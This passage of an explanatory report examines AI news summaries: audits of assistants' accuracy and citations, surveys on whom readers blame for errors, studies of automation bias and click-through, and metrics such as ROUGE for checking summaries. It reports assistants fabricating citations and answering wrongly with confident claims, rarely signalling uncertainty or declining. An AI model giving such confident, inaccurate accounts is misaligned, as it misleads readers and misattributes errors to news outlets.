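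The assistants have changed since the tests. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash. By the time the report appeared in October 2025, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as the default for free users, and the companies have released much more capable models since. The 45% figure therefore measures assistants in the early summer of 2025 and is a poor estimate of how often they fail now.

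The EBU said at publication that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further round seems to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still campaigning with the 2025 figures in July 2026, at an event alongside United Nations talks on AI in Geneva. The lack of a new round is probably partly due to the method's heavy reliance on human reviewers, which the EBU's report acknowledges makes it hard to run regularly.

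Other researchers have tested newer assistants on news, but with different tasks, so their results can't show whether the 45% has fallen. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about BBC stories. When the chatbots answered freely for a day, accuracy dropped by 16–17%, so multiple-choice scores probably overstate the assistants' accuracy. *NewsBench* (2026) grades the sources that AI answers cite, using a language model calibrated against experts' ratings instead of a human rater. NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, worked with the ratings company NewsGuard to test AI tools on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

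### The Tow Center's citation test

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a narrower human audit that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in February 2025. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

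The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and xAI's Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Grok 3 produced 154 links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but its answers signaled uncertainty only 15 times, and it never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more queries right than the free versions but also more wrong, because they declined less often. Deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts.

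The researchers never asked the assistants for a summary, so these figures are not error rates for summaries. People rarely paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and the researchers acknowledge that their design may not reflect typical use. They also ran each query only once, although the same prompt can produce different answers. The test does support the EBU's finding on sourcing, and it relies much less on a rater's opinion because a rater can check whether a link leads to the right article.

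The researchers asked all the companies for comment. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citations, and Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions about which pages its software may visit, but neither addressed the findings. Mark Howard, the chief operating officer of Time magazine, which has deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, expected the products to keep improving. He also put some of the responsibility on readers, telling the Columbia Journalism Review that if anyone believed these free products would be 100% accurate, "then shame on them".

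## Whom readers blame when a summary is wrong

Howard blamed readers who believe a free product completely. Publishers worry more that readers will blame the newspaper or broadcaster named in the answer, and the BBC worked with Ipsos to find out how many do. Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults in May 2025, and another 36 people took part in six workshops. The BBC published the results that October as *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, on the same day as the EBU's test of assistants.

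Half of the people in the survey saw an AI summary, and the other half saw the same summary with a note that journalists had found an error in it. The survey covered four types of error: a wrong fact, a mistake about the source, an opinion presented as fact, and an opinion that the AI had added. These match four of the five criteria in the EBU's test. The survey did not cover the fifth, missing context, so it provides little evidence on how people react when a summary leaves out a qualification.

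### Responsibility, blame and quick agreement

The study has three measures that are easy to confuse.

| What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the quality of AI answers | AI providers 36%, government or regulators 31%, news providers 23% |
| Who is to blame for an error | The technology 20%, the companies that provide it 18%, news providers 13% |
| Whether to hold the news source responsible for errors | 35% quickly agreed |

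The BBC does not always distinguish blame from responsibility. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, quotes a BBC passage that begins "People don't just blame the AI assistant for the error" and then gives the figures for responsibility. Those figures describe three different duties: AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, the government should set and enforce rules, and news providers should answer for material that carries their name. Someone who assigns the BBC that last duty is not accusing it of making the mistake.

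The 35% is the highest of the three figures for news providers, but also the weakest evidence of blame. It is the share of people who agreed quickly, which researchers take as a sign of a gut reaction. People tend to agree with a statement when they are offered no alternative, and those who hold the news source responsible may also hold the AI company responsible.

The BBC's description of the statement also refers to errors in "AI-generated news". If participants saw the same phrase, some may have pictured a news site that publishes its own AI-generated text, as Bloomberg does. In that case, blaming the outlet would be fair. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* describes a separate survey of AI in the media, in which 63% of people looked to government and independent regulators for governance but still held media brands directly responsible.

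The best estimate of the share of people who blame the outlet is therefore 13%. The technology and its providers each attracted more blame. Still, that is a lot of people to blame an outlet for an error that someone else's software made.

The technology and the companies behind it drew almost equal blame, even though software can't apologise or pay compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, suggests that people disagree about whether an AI system can be at fault. The AI system received some of the blame in only 97 of 389 records. One juror gave 65% of the fault to a system that had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first", and would not separately blame a company that had no direct part in the deletion.

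In the second phase of that experiment, jurors shifted more blame from the AI system to the victim or the user than a proportional redistribution would explain. They were deciding legal disputes and had no news outlet to blame, so their decisions can't be compared with the BBC's percentages. But if readers of summaries think similarly, some of the blame they take off the software may fall on whoever believed it, which was roughly Howard's position.

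### Wrong dates and changed meanings

In the workshops, whom people blamed depended on the type of error. They blamed the AI tool for a wrong date, but were more likely to hold the named outlet responsible if the summary had changed the meaning of a story.

This is probably because a wrong date looks like a computer error, while many people already suspect journalists of slanting their accounts. A reader in Aldbrook who learned that the summary's £6 million repair estimate was wrong would probably blame the software. A reader who read that the council had closed the pool "in a panic over nothing", with the local paper named as the source, might well conclude that the paper had taken sides, and nothing in the sentence would make them suspect a language model.

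In the EBU's test, opinions presented as fact were much rarer than factual errors, which is some comfort to publishers. Missing context was a more common problem, and it can also change a story's meaning. The workshops were far too small to show how often people reason like this, but they help explain why somebody might blame a broadcaster for a sentence it never wrote.

Readers may blame the wrong outlet. Ponsford describes a case in which Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Its answer cited a satirical segment on Radio France but linked to a video from The Telegraph. Anyone who followed the link to see who was responsible would have found a British newspaper that had nothing to do with the segment.

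### Reacting to an error and noticing one

The note told survey participants about the error, so the study measures how people react once they know that a summary is wrong. It can't show how many would have noticed by themselves. Participants also knew that AI had written the summary. Someone who saw the false line about Luigi Mangione beside the BBC's logo, and later heard that he was alive and well in custody, would have had to work out that Apple's software was involved. Many would have concluded that the BBC had got it wrong.

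For that reason, 13% may be too low for cases where the AI's part is hard to see. The note may also have lowered the figure, since it credited journalists with finding the error. But readers don't blame an outlet for an error they don't notice.

A rough calculation shows that uncertainty about how many readers notice errors matters more than the choice between the BBC's measures of blame, 13% and 35%. In the EBU's test, 15% of answers that referred to a broadcaster's content misrepresented it. If one reader in ten noticed, a number chosen only for illustration, and 13% of those blamed the broadcaster, about two in every thousand answers that referred to its content would lead a reader to blame it. With the 35% measure, the result would be about five in a thousand. If every reader noticed and 13% blamed the broadcaster, it would be about twenty in a thousand.

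The survey also covered trust in the AI summary itself. Eidosmedia's *Is Gen AI a Trustworthy News Source?* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells publishing software, quotes the results. A wrong fact would have a major impact on trust for 84% of people, an opinion presented as fact for 81%, a mistake about the source for 76% and an opinion added by the AI for 73%. After participants learned that summaries may contain mistakes, 45% said they would be less likely to ask AI about the news. The share who instinctively disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 percentage points.

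People do not always predict their own behaviour well, and the use of AI for news has kept rising. Simon reports that 9% of people now use AI for news in the six countries the Reuters Institute has surveyed since 2024, up from 6% in 2025. Many of them must have heard that AI makes mistakes.

Reports of past experience are also less dramatic. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) examined how people respond when a language model makes something up. In that study, 49% said that such errors had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant one. Many people adjust their trust to the task. One participant trusted AI completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

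Some of those who lost trust seem to have lost it during the study, when they saw an example of a made-up answer. "Damn, now I have even less trust", one wrote. The BBC's participants may have reacted similarly. A survey that measures people's trust immediately after showing them an error does so when they are most suspicious, and some of them will probably be using the same assistant again a week later.

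The BBC has an interest in this result, as it had in the EBU's. IPPR, a British think tank, reports in *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* that the BBC has threatened Perplexity with legal action for using its content without permission. Because Ipsos did the fieldwork, the numbers are unlikely to be wrong, but this is less of a safeguard against presenting them selectively. The press release, which appears in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, correctly states that people "blame news providers as well as AI developers", but does not make clear that news providers came last.

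### How many people trust AI answers

A reader who never believed a summary has less reason to be angry with anyone when it turns out to be wrong. Estimates of how many people believe AI answers about news range from about a fifth to almost three quarters, mainly because researchers asked different groups different questions.

The lowest estimate of trust in news from AI comes from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, which used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 20% of all respondents and 44% of users trust news from AI chatbots. The highest estimate comes from the institute's separate survey of nine countries, where Simon reports that 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted the answers.

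| Who answered | What they trusted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the Digital News Report | News from AI chatbots | 20% |
| Those who do not use the chatbots | News from AI chatbots | 17% |
| Those who do use them | News from AI chatbots | 44% |
| People in nine countries who had used AI for news | The answers they got | 72% |
| UK adults in the BBC and Ipsos survey | AI to produce accurate summaries | Just over a third |

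The 20% trust figure is mostly the opinion of people with no experience of what they are judging. Trust is 44% among users and 17% among non-users, so users must make up only about one person in nine for the average to be 20%. That is close to the 10% who use chatbots for news every week, so "users" here very likely means people who get news from chatbots, a much smaller group than everyone who has tried ChatGPT.

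Both the 44% and the 72% then describe people who use AI for news, so the gap between them needs another explanation. The countries differ, and so do the questions. One question asks about trust in "news from AI chatbots", a category that includes chatbots the person has never opened. The other asks whether people trust the answers they received themselves, and they may be reluctant to admit that they have been relying on something they don't trust.

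Neither figure shows that using AI makes people trust it. People who distrust chatbots mostly avoid them, and anyone who gave up after a bad error no longer counts as a user, so trust among the remaining users would probably be high even if a fair number had left. High trust also doesn't show that the answers deserve it, although people who use a tool every week have some basis for an opinion. Simon adds that many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy.

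The BBC's figure is higher than the 20%, even though it also covers people who don't use AI for news. The BBC asked about producing accurate summaries, which is an easier task to trust a machine with than news in general. Among people under 35, the share was almost half. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* says 42% of all adults trust AI "completely". That is hard to reconcile with the press release, which is closer to the source.

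### A survey for publishers

The most recent British figures come from an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. The trade magazine Press Gazette published the results in three articles in July 2026. Their author, Richard Reeves, writes as a member of the publishing industry, referring to "our intellectual property" and "our traffic".

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) has its headline finding in its title, but its evidence is mainly about clicking. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. Reeves's interpretation is that the rest have what they wanted or ask the chatbot their next question.

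That reading is plausible, but "good enough" is an interpretation. A person who doesn't click may be satisfied, busy or uninterested, and only some of them will have considered whether the answer was reliable. Still, many answers are good enough. Someone who wants to know which countries are hosting the World Cup has little to gain from opening an article about it.

Reeves (2026), in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports that more than 90% of survey respondents who completely trusted the cited source trusted the AI answer. The share was about 25% among those who neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% among those who completely distrusted it.

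Reeves concludes that readers' view of the outlet determines whether they trust the answer, but the figures show only that the two are correlated. People who are more trusting in general would rate both the BBC and the chatbot highly. A better test would show people the same answer with randomly assigned outlet names. Still, the range from 10% to 90% is so wide that the name probably has some effect.

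If an outlet's name does affect whether readers believe a summary, a well-regarded outlet makes a false summary more believable. An invented quotation from the Sharon Graham interview would do more harm if attributed to the BBC than to an unknown blog, because more people would believe it. The outlets with the best reputations therefore have the most to lose from a misattribution, and they gain nothing from making the answer more credible unless readers click through or the AI company pays them.

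The survey also found that 37% of people did not realise that AI tools can make up information or sources, rising to around 45% among those aged 45 to 54. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a quotation, and who discovers that one credited to the BBC is false, is likely to assume that the BBC published it and blame the BBC for the error.

### Damage to the outlet's reputation

No published experiment seems to measure how a false AI summary affects trust in the outlet it names. The BBC's claim that an error "can dent confidence in the outlet named alongside it" is based on what people said about who was responsible, and people can partly blame an outlet and still read it. Two related lines of research make a loss of trust plausible.

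In the two studies of *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people rated their trust in headlines that a chatbot then judged true or false. When the chatbot judged a false headline true, trust in that headline rose by an average of 0.45 points in the first study and 0.27 in the second. Wrong verdicts on true headlines also shifted trust, presumably downwards. Correct verdicts had larger effects, so people may have noticed some of the mistakes.

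The experiment suggests that an outlet can be harmed without anyone blaming it for an error. A reader who believes a chatbot that says an accurate BBC story is false will think less of the story, and perhaps of the BBC, but remain satisfied with the chatbot. Surveys about blame won't detect this because the reader doesn't know there was an error. The experiment did not test whether doubts about one headline add up to doubts about the outlet.

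Research on labels deals more directly with outlets. According to the review of earlier work in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think them less accurate, regardless of whether they were true or whether AI had written them. In another experiment, readers rated labelled articles as accurate and fair but found them less trustworthy. People also trusted outlets that produce news with AI less than outlets that produce it with trained journalists, particularly for political news.

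A publisher that puts AI summaries on its own articles may lose some trust even if every summary is correct. When another company writes the summaries, a label like Apple's protects the publisher only if readers see it and understand that it applies to the sentence that names the outlet.

National figures can't settle whether errors in AI summaries damage trust in the outlets they name. The Digital News Report found trust in news at its lowest since the series began in 2015, but only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, so AI summaries can't explain much of the fall. A fairly simple experiment could test the effect directly. Researchers could show some people an accurate summary that names an outlet, others a distorted one that names it, and others the same distorted text without the name. They would measure trust in the outlet straight away, then reveal the error to half of each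 group and measure trust again. The first measurement would detect harm from errors readers hadn't noticed, and the second would detect whether readers blame the outlet once they know about the error.

Such an experiment might also show that some outlets gain an audience. The 45% of people who told Ipsos they would be less likely to ask AI about the news would have to get it somewhere else, and a broadcaster they already trust is an obvious choice.

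## Whether readers notice errors and check sources

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and clinics long before search engines wrote summaries. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and others with instruments alone. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), and many followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation Bias* (2012) pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people who monitored an automated system while also steering and managing fuel overlooked many of its failures, while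 people who only had to monitor it caught most of them.

Someone who reads a summary can make both kinds of error. A reader who believes that the Mill Lane pool needs £6 million of repairs has followed a wrong statement, and one who never asks why the council closed the pool has missed an omission. Workload probably matters too, since people read notifications while doing something else. But unlike searchers, the students had correct instruments in view and knew that watching them was part of the task. Most searches also matter much less than a flight, so not checking is often reasonable rather than a sign of bias.

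Even a reader who doubts a summary may not find the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against something else) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the mistake. The article is about chatbots that answer on behalf of an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital, but the research it reviews is mostly on similar settings. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Researchers therefore know much more about whether people act on wrong answers than about whether people suspect the answers are wrong.

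### One-sided summaries on a search page

The largest recent experiment measured what readers believed. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025; not the Xu who audited AI Overviews) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of twelve search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. A control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write it from the same results but to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

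Everything in the summaries was also in the results, so they distorted the sources by omission, like the version of the Aldbrook item that left out the cracked beams. They still shifted people's views slightly. On a six-point scale, where a higher score meant a more favourable view, the control group averaged 3.43, people who saw a summary of benefits averaged 3.81, and people who saw a summary of harms averaged 3.05. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so roughly 60% of the people who saw a summary leaned further in its direction than the average person in the control group.

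Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to eat or drink, but summaries of benefits had no statistically significant effect on intentions. Moving the summary from the middle to the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or support for regulation. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic.

About a fifth of participants, 387 people, answered incorrectly when the researchers asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. Some had overlooked the summary, and others reported one that wasn't there. The label was small, and people may have read the text without noticing who or what wrote it. The results were much the same without these participants.

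Nobody asked participants whether the summary was one-sided, so the experiment did not test whether they noticed. It does show that having the sources nearby is not enough to prevent a shift in attitudes, since the other half of the argument was on the same page, where people spent about a minute and a half on average. However, participants had not chosen the question and could not open any of the results. The researchers also measured attitudes straight afterwards, and a shift this small may fade within hours.

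### Summaries beside the reviews they condense

Amazon shows shoppers an AI summary of customer reviews on the same page as the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to compare a summary's influence with that of its sources. They asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four reviews, and again after seeing the other. The researchers had rewritten Amazon's summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative version, and in half the cases the summary contradicted the reviews.

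This experiment also measured belief, through attitudes and stated intentions to buy. Ratings moved towards the summary by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Summaries had much less influence on people who had already read the reviews, while reviews had about equal influence whether they were read first or second. When the two disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI". The researchers had predicted that participants would side more with the summaries.

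Readers can become sceptical of a summary when they see its sources. The percentage of readers who felt they had enough information fell from 89% when the summary and reviews agreed to 81% when they conflicted.

Wang and colleagues also argue that people underestimate how much summaries affect them. The summary moved people's ratings more than the reviews did in 27–28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. The claim that summaries were influential about twice as often as people reported is a rough estimate based on these two numbers, from an analysis the researchers had not planned. They also report that in about 28% of cases people ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had moved them more, which would leave almost no cases where people correctly credited the summary.

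Part of the gap may also have a more innocent explanation. Suppose a shopper reads a positive summary, raises her rating, and then reads four positive reviews that confirm the summary. She has no reason to change her rating again, so the method counts the whole change as the summary's effect. She may sensibly say that the reviews helped her more, because they convinced her that the summary was right.

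### Planted errors

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring detection. The researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people (average age 22) use the chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. Participants could also use a search engine. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, then looked for the planted errors in the finished work. This measures reliance rather than detection, because it can't distinguish people who missed an error from those who noticed it and left it in.

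Participants who let more errors through did more copying and pasting, often didn't read the task carefully, and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Those who let fewer through read the instructions first and edited what they pasted. Some participants doubted a false statement, tried to verify it by asking the chatbot that had produced it a follow-up question, and then accepted it.

These are correlations, and people who find a task difficult may both copy more and miss more errors. The researchers also set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot, which makes the experiment a better guide to students with deadlines than to people reading the news. Unlike a survey, the experiment's logs show that people may remember checking an answer when they only asked the chatbot again.

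### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann et al., 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, conducted for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public information campaigns. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% thought it never does. The survey included an open-ended question about whether, why and how people check AI output. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do.

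The survey measured what people say they do, not whether they notice errors or rely on the answers. Asking people how they check also suggests that they should, and the 890 who filled in the box may have been more interested in the subject than those who left it empty. The reasons they gave are more informative than the percentage. People check when the topic is important, when a mistake would embarrass them at work, or when they have found mistakes in the AI's answers before. A quarter of them described comparing the answer with another source, often through an ordinary search. Those who don't check mostly trust the AI, use it for unimportant things or want to save time; one person wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick".

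About one in nine said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This can catch a summary that describes a pope as both in office and dead, but not a plausible error such as "The Mill Lane pool will reopen in March". Kelley and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, make the same point and add that people may check less as mistakes become rarer and subtler. A few respondents had already stopped checking because the answers were usually right, which is a fair inference from experience but leaves them exposed to the exceptions.

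### Clicks on the sources

Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, surveyed people in six countries who had recently seen AI answers in search results about how often they click through to the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded two weeks of browsing by 1,065 US Chrome users in early 2026.

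| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | People who say they always or often click the sources of AI search answers | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits to a results page with an AI summary that led to a click on an ordinary result | 8% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits to such a page that led to a click on a link in the summary | 1% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches with an AI Overview that led to at least one click on an unpaid link to another site | 28% |

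Simon and colleagues call their survey "broadly in line" with Pew's records, but the gap seems too large for that. If the 33% who said they click "often" did so in only every second search, they alone would click a source in about 17% of all searches with a summary, and another 37% said they click sometimes. Pew found clicks on the summary's own links in 1% of visits. People may be exaggerating, counting clicks on ordinary results as well, or thinking of the searches that mattered to them. Someone who opens the sources for one medical question a week and ignores them for 20 trivial ones might honestly answer "often".

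Pew's figures are probably too low. Its researchers did not see the original results pages, so they repeated the searches in April and counted a click only if the next page a person visited was among the new results or the first three links in the new summary. If Google's results had changed by then, the researchers would have missed some real clicks. Agarwal and Sen's software recorded clicks directly, which may explain much of the difference between their 28% and Pew's combined 9%, although their study covered only desktop computers and excluded people who rarely browse.

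Pew found that people clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits without a summary and 8% of visits with one, but the kinds of search that get a summary differ from those that don't, so the summary may not be the reason. Testing whether it is requires removing summaries at random. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension hid AI Overviews from one group and moved the other results up to fill the space. For searches that would have triggered an overview, the group that saw it made 0.38 clicks per search and the group that didn't made 0.61, a 38% reduction. For other searches, the two groups behaved alike. A June 2026 revision of the paper raised the estimate to 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

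One group of participants lost AI Overviews for two weeks, and the other kept them. More than 95% of each group said they had noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure, so most people who lost the overviews apparently did not miss them. They also rated the ease of finding information and the quality of the results no differently from the other group.

People who click on a source may not be checking the answer. Simon and colleagues found that 46% of people who trust AI search answers say they always or often click the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrust them. If people clicked mainly to test the answers, we would expect those who distrust them to click more. The researchers suggest that people click to learn more, or that those who click come to trust the answers because the sources support them. People can also check without clicking, by reading the other results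 on the page or searching again, and several survey respondents described using an AI answer as a first pass before looking elsewhere.

Readers seldom click the summary's own links, which would be the most direct way to check it. In a later article on the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that these links accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an AI Overview, people clicked on a cited source about three times per hundred such searches.

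Even in the group that never saw AI Overviews, about half of all searches led to no outside site. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports a newer industry estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended that way, with or without a summary. People have long taken answers from the results page, but those answers used to be extracts from the pages themselves, which can't introduce errors the way a language model can.

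### 42% or 4%

Reports on the Digital News Report 2026 differ widely on how often people who get news from chatbots look at the sources. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026) gives 42% as the share of chatbot users who always or often click through to the original news source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) puts the share at 4%, apparently of active users, and PPC Land also describes the 4% as a share of chatbot users.

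The 4% and 42% figures are consistent if the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed and the 42% is a share of those who use chatbots for news. About 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is 4.2%. PPC Land adds that the 4% figure was no higher than 8% in any of 27 countries. That would be very hard to reconcile with an average of 42% if both figures described chatbot users.

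PPC Land reports that 4% click through from AI tools, compared with 19% from search results and 17% from social media. If all three are shares of everyone, rather than of each service's users, the difference largely reflects how many people use each service for news. It doesn't show that chatbot users are less willing to open a source.

The 42% is still self-reported, so it deserves the same doubt as the 33% for search. Chatbot users are also unusually interested in news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 38% of chatbot users count as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. As chatbots attract people with less interest in news, the share who click will probably fall.

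### Warnings, citations and placement

A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is the easiest remedy to add, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, some with its usual warning and some without. The warning did not change how readily they took the advice. Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to mark phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. General statements about mistakes were unpopular, while four times as many people liked "Verify the results" as disliked it. This doesn't show that people would follow the instruction, and Apple's red warning about news summaries already contains similar advice.

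Even a general warning that worked could lead readers to reject correct summaries. Suppose that 10 summaries in 100 are wrong and a warning makes readers reject 20 of the 100 at random. On average, they would avoid two errors and discard 18 correct summaries. Another study in the review found a similar pattern. Measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

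Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A news summary could carry a note that the software often drops conditions from announcements about the future, which would help in the Mill Lane pool case. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked for this sort of information, including which topics are more reliable and what percentage of answers are wrong. To provide it, the company would have to measure and publish its failures. None of the studies in the review compared topics within one experiment, so it is unclear whether people scrutinise some topics more than others.

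Software can also highlight the words to which the model assigns the least confidence. This has changed people's behaviour in experiments, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that organisations will want to display the highlighting. It also depends on the model's confidence being low where the model is wrong, and Liu and colleagues note that models estimate their own certainty poorly. If the model assigned high confidence to the £6 million, the figure would appear without a highlight and look more reliable than it would in a summary with no highlighting.

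The evidence for visible citations is stronger. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, also in the review, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation may only make an answer feel complete, while a source makes it easier to check. But participants in an experiment have a task to finish and a researcher watching, and the browsing records suggest that few people at home open the links. For those who don't, a citation may make the summary look well supported whether or not the cited page supports it.

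Designers can make people think, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. This can reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, but Liu and colleagues point out that it demands effort and may lead people to reject good advice. Search engines also seem unlikely to ask users for an answer before showing one. Liu and colleagues would prefer software that steps in only when someone's behaviour suggests that they are copying without reading. Most users would then not be interrupted, but the software would have to record how they click and type.

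Putting the summary lower on the page requires only some scrolling from readers. In Wang and colleagues' study, shoppers were hard to sway with a summary once they had read the reviews, and Xu, Dash and colleagues found somewhat weaker effects on attitudes when the summary was in the middle of the page. In Agarwal and Sen's data, AI Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top. Google had not placed them at random, so the searches with lower overviews may have been of a different kind, but all three studies suggest that a summary has less effect when it comes later. People who want a quick answer would have to look further down for it, though this may be a small inconvenience, given that Agarwal and Sen's participants were just as satisfied with no overviews at all.

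## How software checks a summary against its source

People rarely open the links to the sources, and checking by hand is slow. The EBU needed 271 journalists to review about 3,000 answers. Software can compare tens of thousands of summaries with their sources, and repeat the check whenever a company changes its model. But the software makes mistakes too, and two programs can give very different error rates for the same summaries because they count different things.

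### Word overlap

ROUGE, for many years the usual way to score a machine's summary, dates from 2003. It compares the summary with a reference, which is a summary of the same text by a person. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words they share:

> ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reference + words in the summary)

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, so it takes some account of word order.

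Suppose the reference for the Aldbrook item is its first sentence, "Aldbrook council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool." One model reverses the decision by adding one word, and another writes a faithful paraphrase.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Claims the source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aldbrook council voted 7–4 on Tuesday not to close the Mill Lane swimming pool." | 96% | 88% | 2 of 3 |
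| "Councillors have decided to shut the Mill Lane pool." | 45% | 20% | 1 of 1 |

The false summary has 14 words and shares 13 with the 13-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 26 ÷ 27. The paraphrase shares only "to", "the", "Mill", "Lane" and "pool", so it scores 10 ÷ 22. Word overlap ranks the false summary far above the true paraphrase. A program that checks each claim separately would find that the council voted on Tuesday and that the vote was 7–4, but that the council did not vote to keep the pool open.

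In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) tested how well word overlap indicates that a summary is faithful to its source. They had several models summarize 500 BBC articles in one sentence each, and three people marked any words that the article did not support. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, correlated only weakly with their judgements of faithfulness, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

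The reference summaries were the opening sentences of BBC articles, with the rest of each article as the source, and 77% of them contained something that the rest did not support. Journalists often put a fact in the opening and don't repeat it. Those sentences were presumably true, but a model that learned to imitate them would learn to add facts of its own. When the best model in the study added facts, they were wrong more than 90% of the time.

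### Entailment and question answering

Later methods compare the summary with the source itself, estimating whether the source entails the summary. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. Researchers train a classifier on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, and then give it the article and the summary. The summary's score is the probability that the classifier assigns to entailment. A good classifier would give a low score to the reversed Aldbrook summary, which contradicts the article.

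Entailment was the best of the automatic measures that Maynez and colleagues tried, with a correlation of 0.43. *FEQA*, also from 2020, found no significant correlation in most of its own tests. One likely reason for the uneven results is that the classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences, while a news article has dozens of sentences.

*FEQA* proposed a method based on questions. Software turns the summary into questions, answers them from the source, and compares the answers:

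> score = questions with matching answers ÷ all questions

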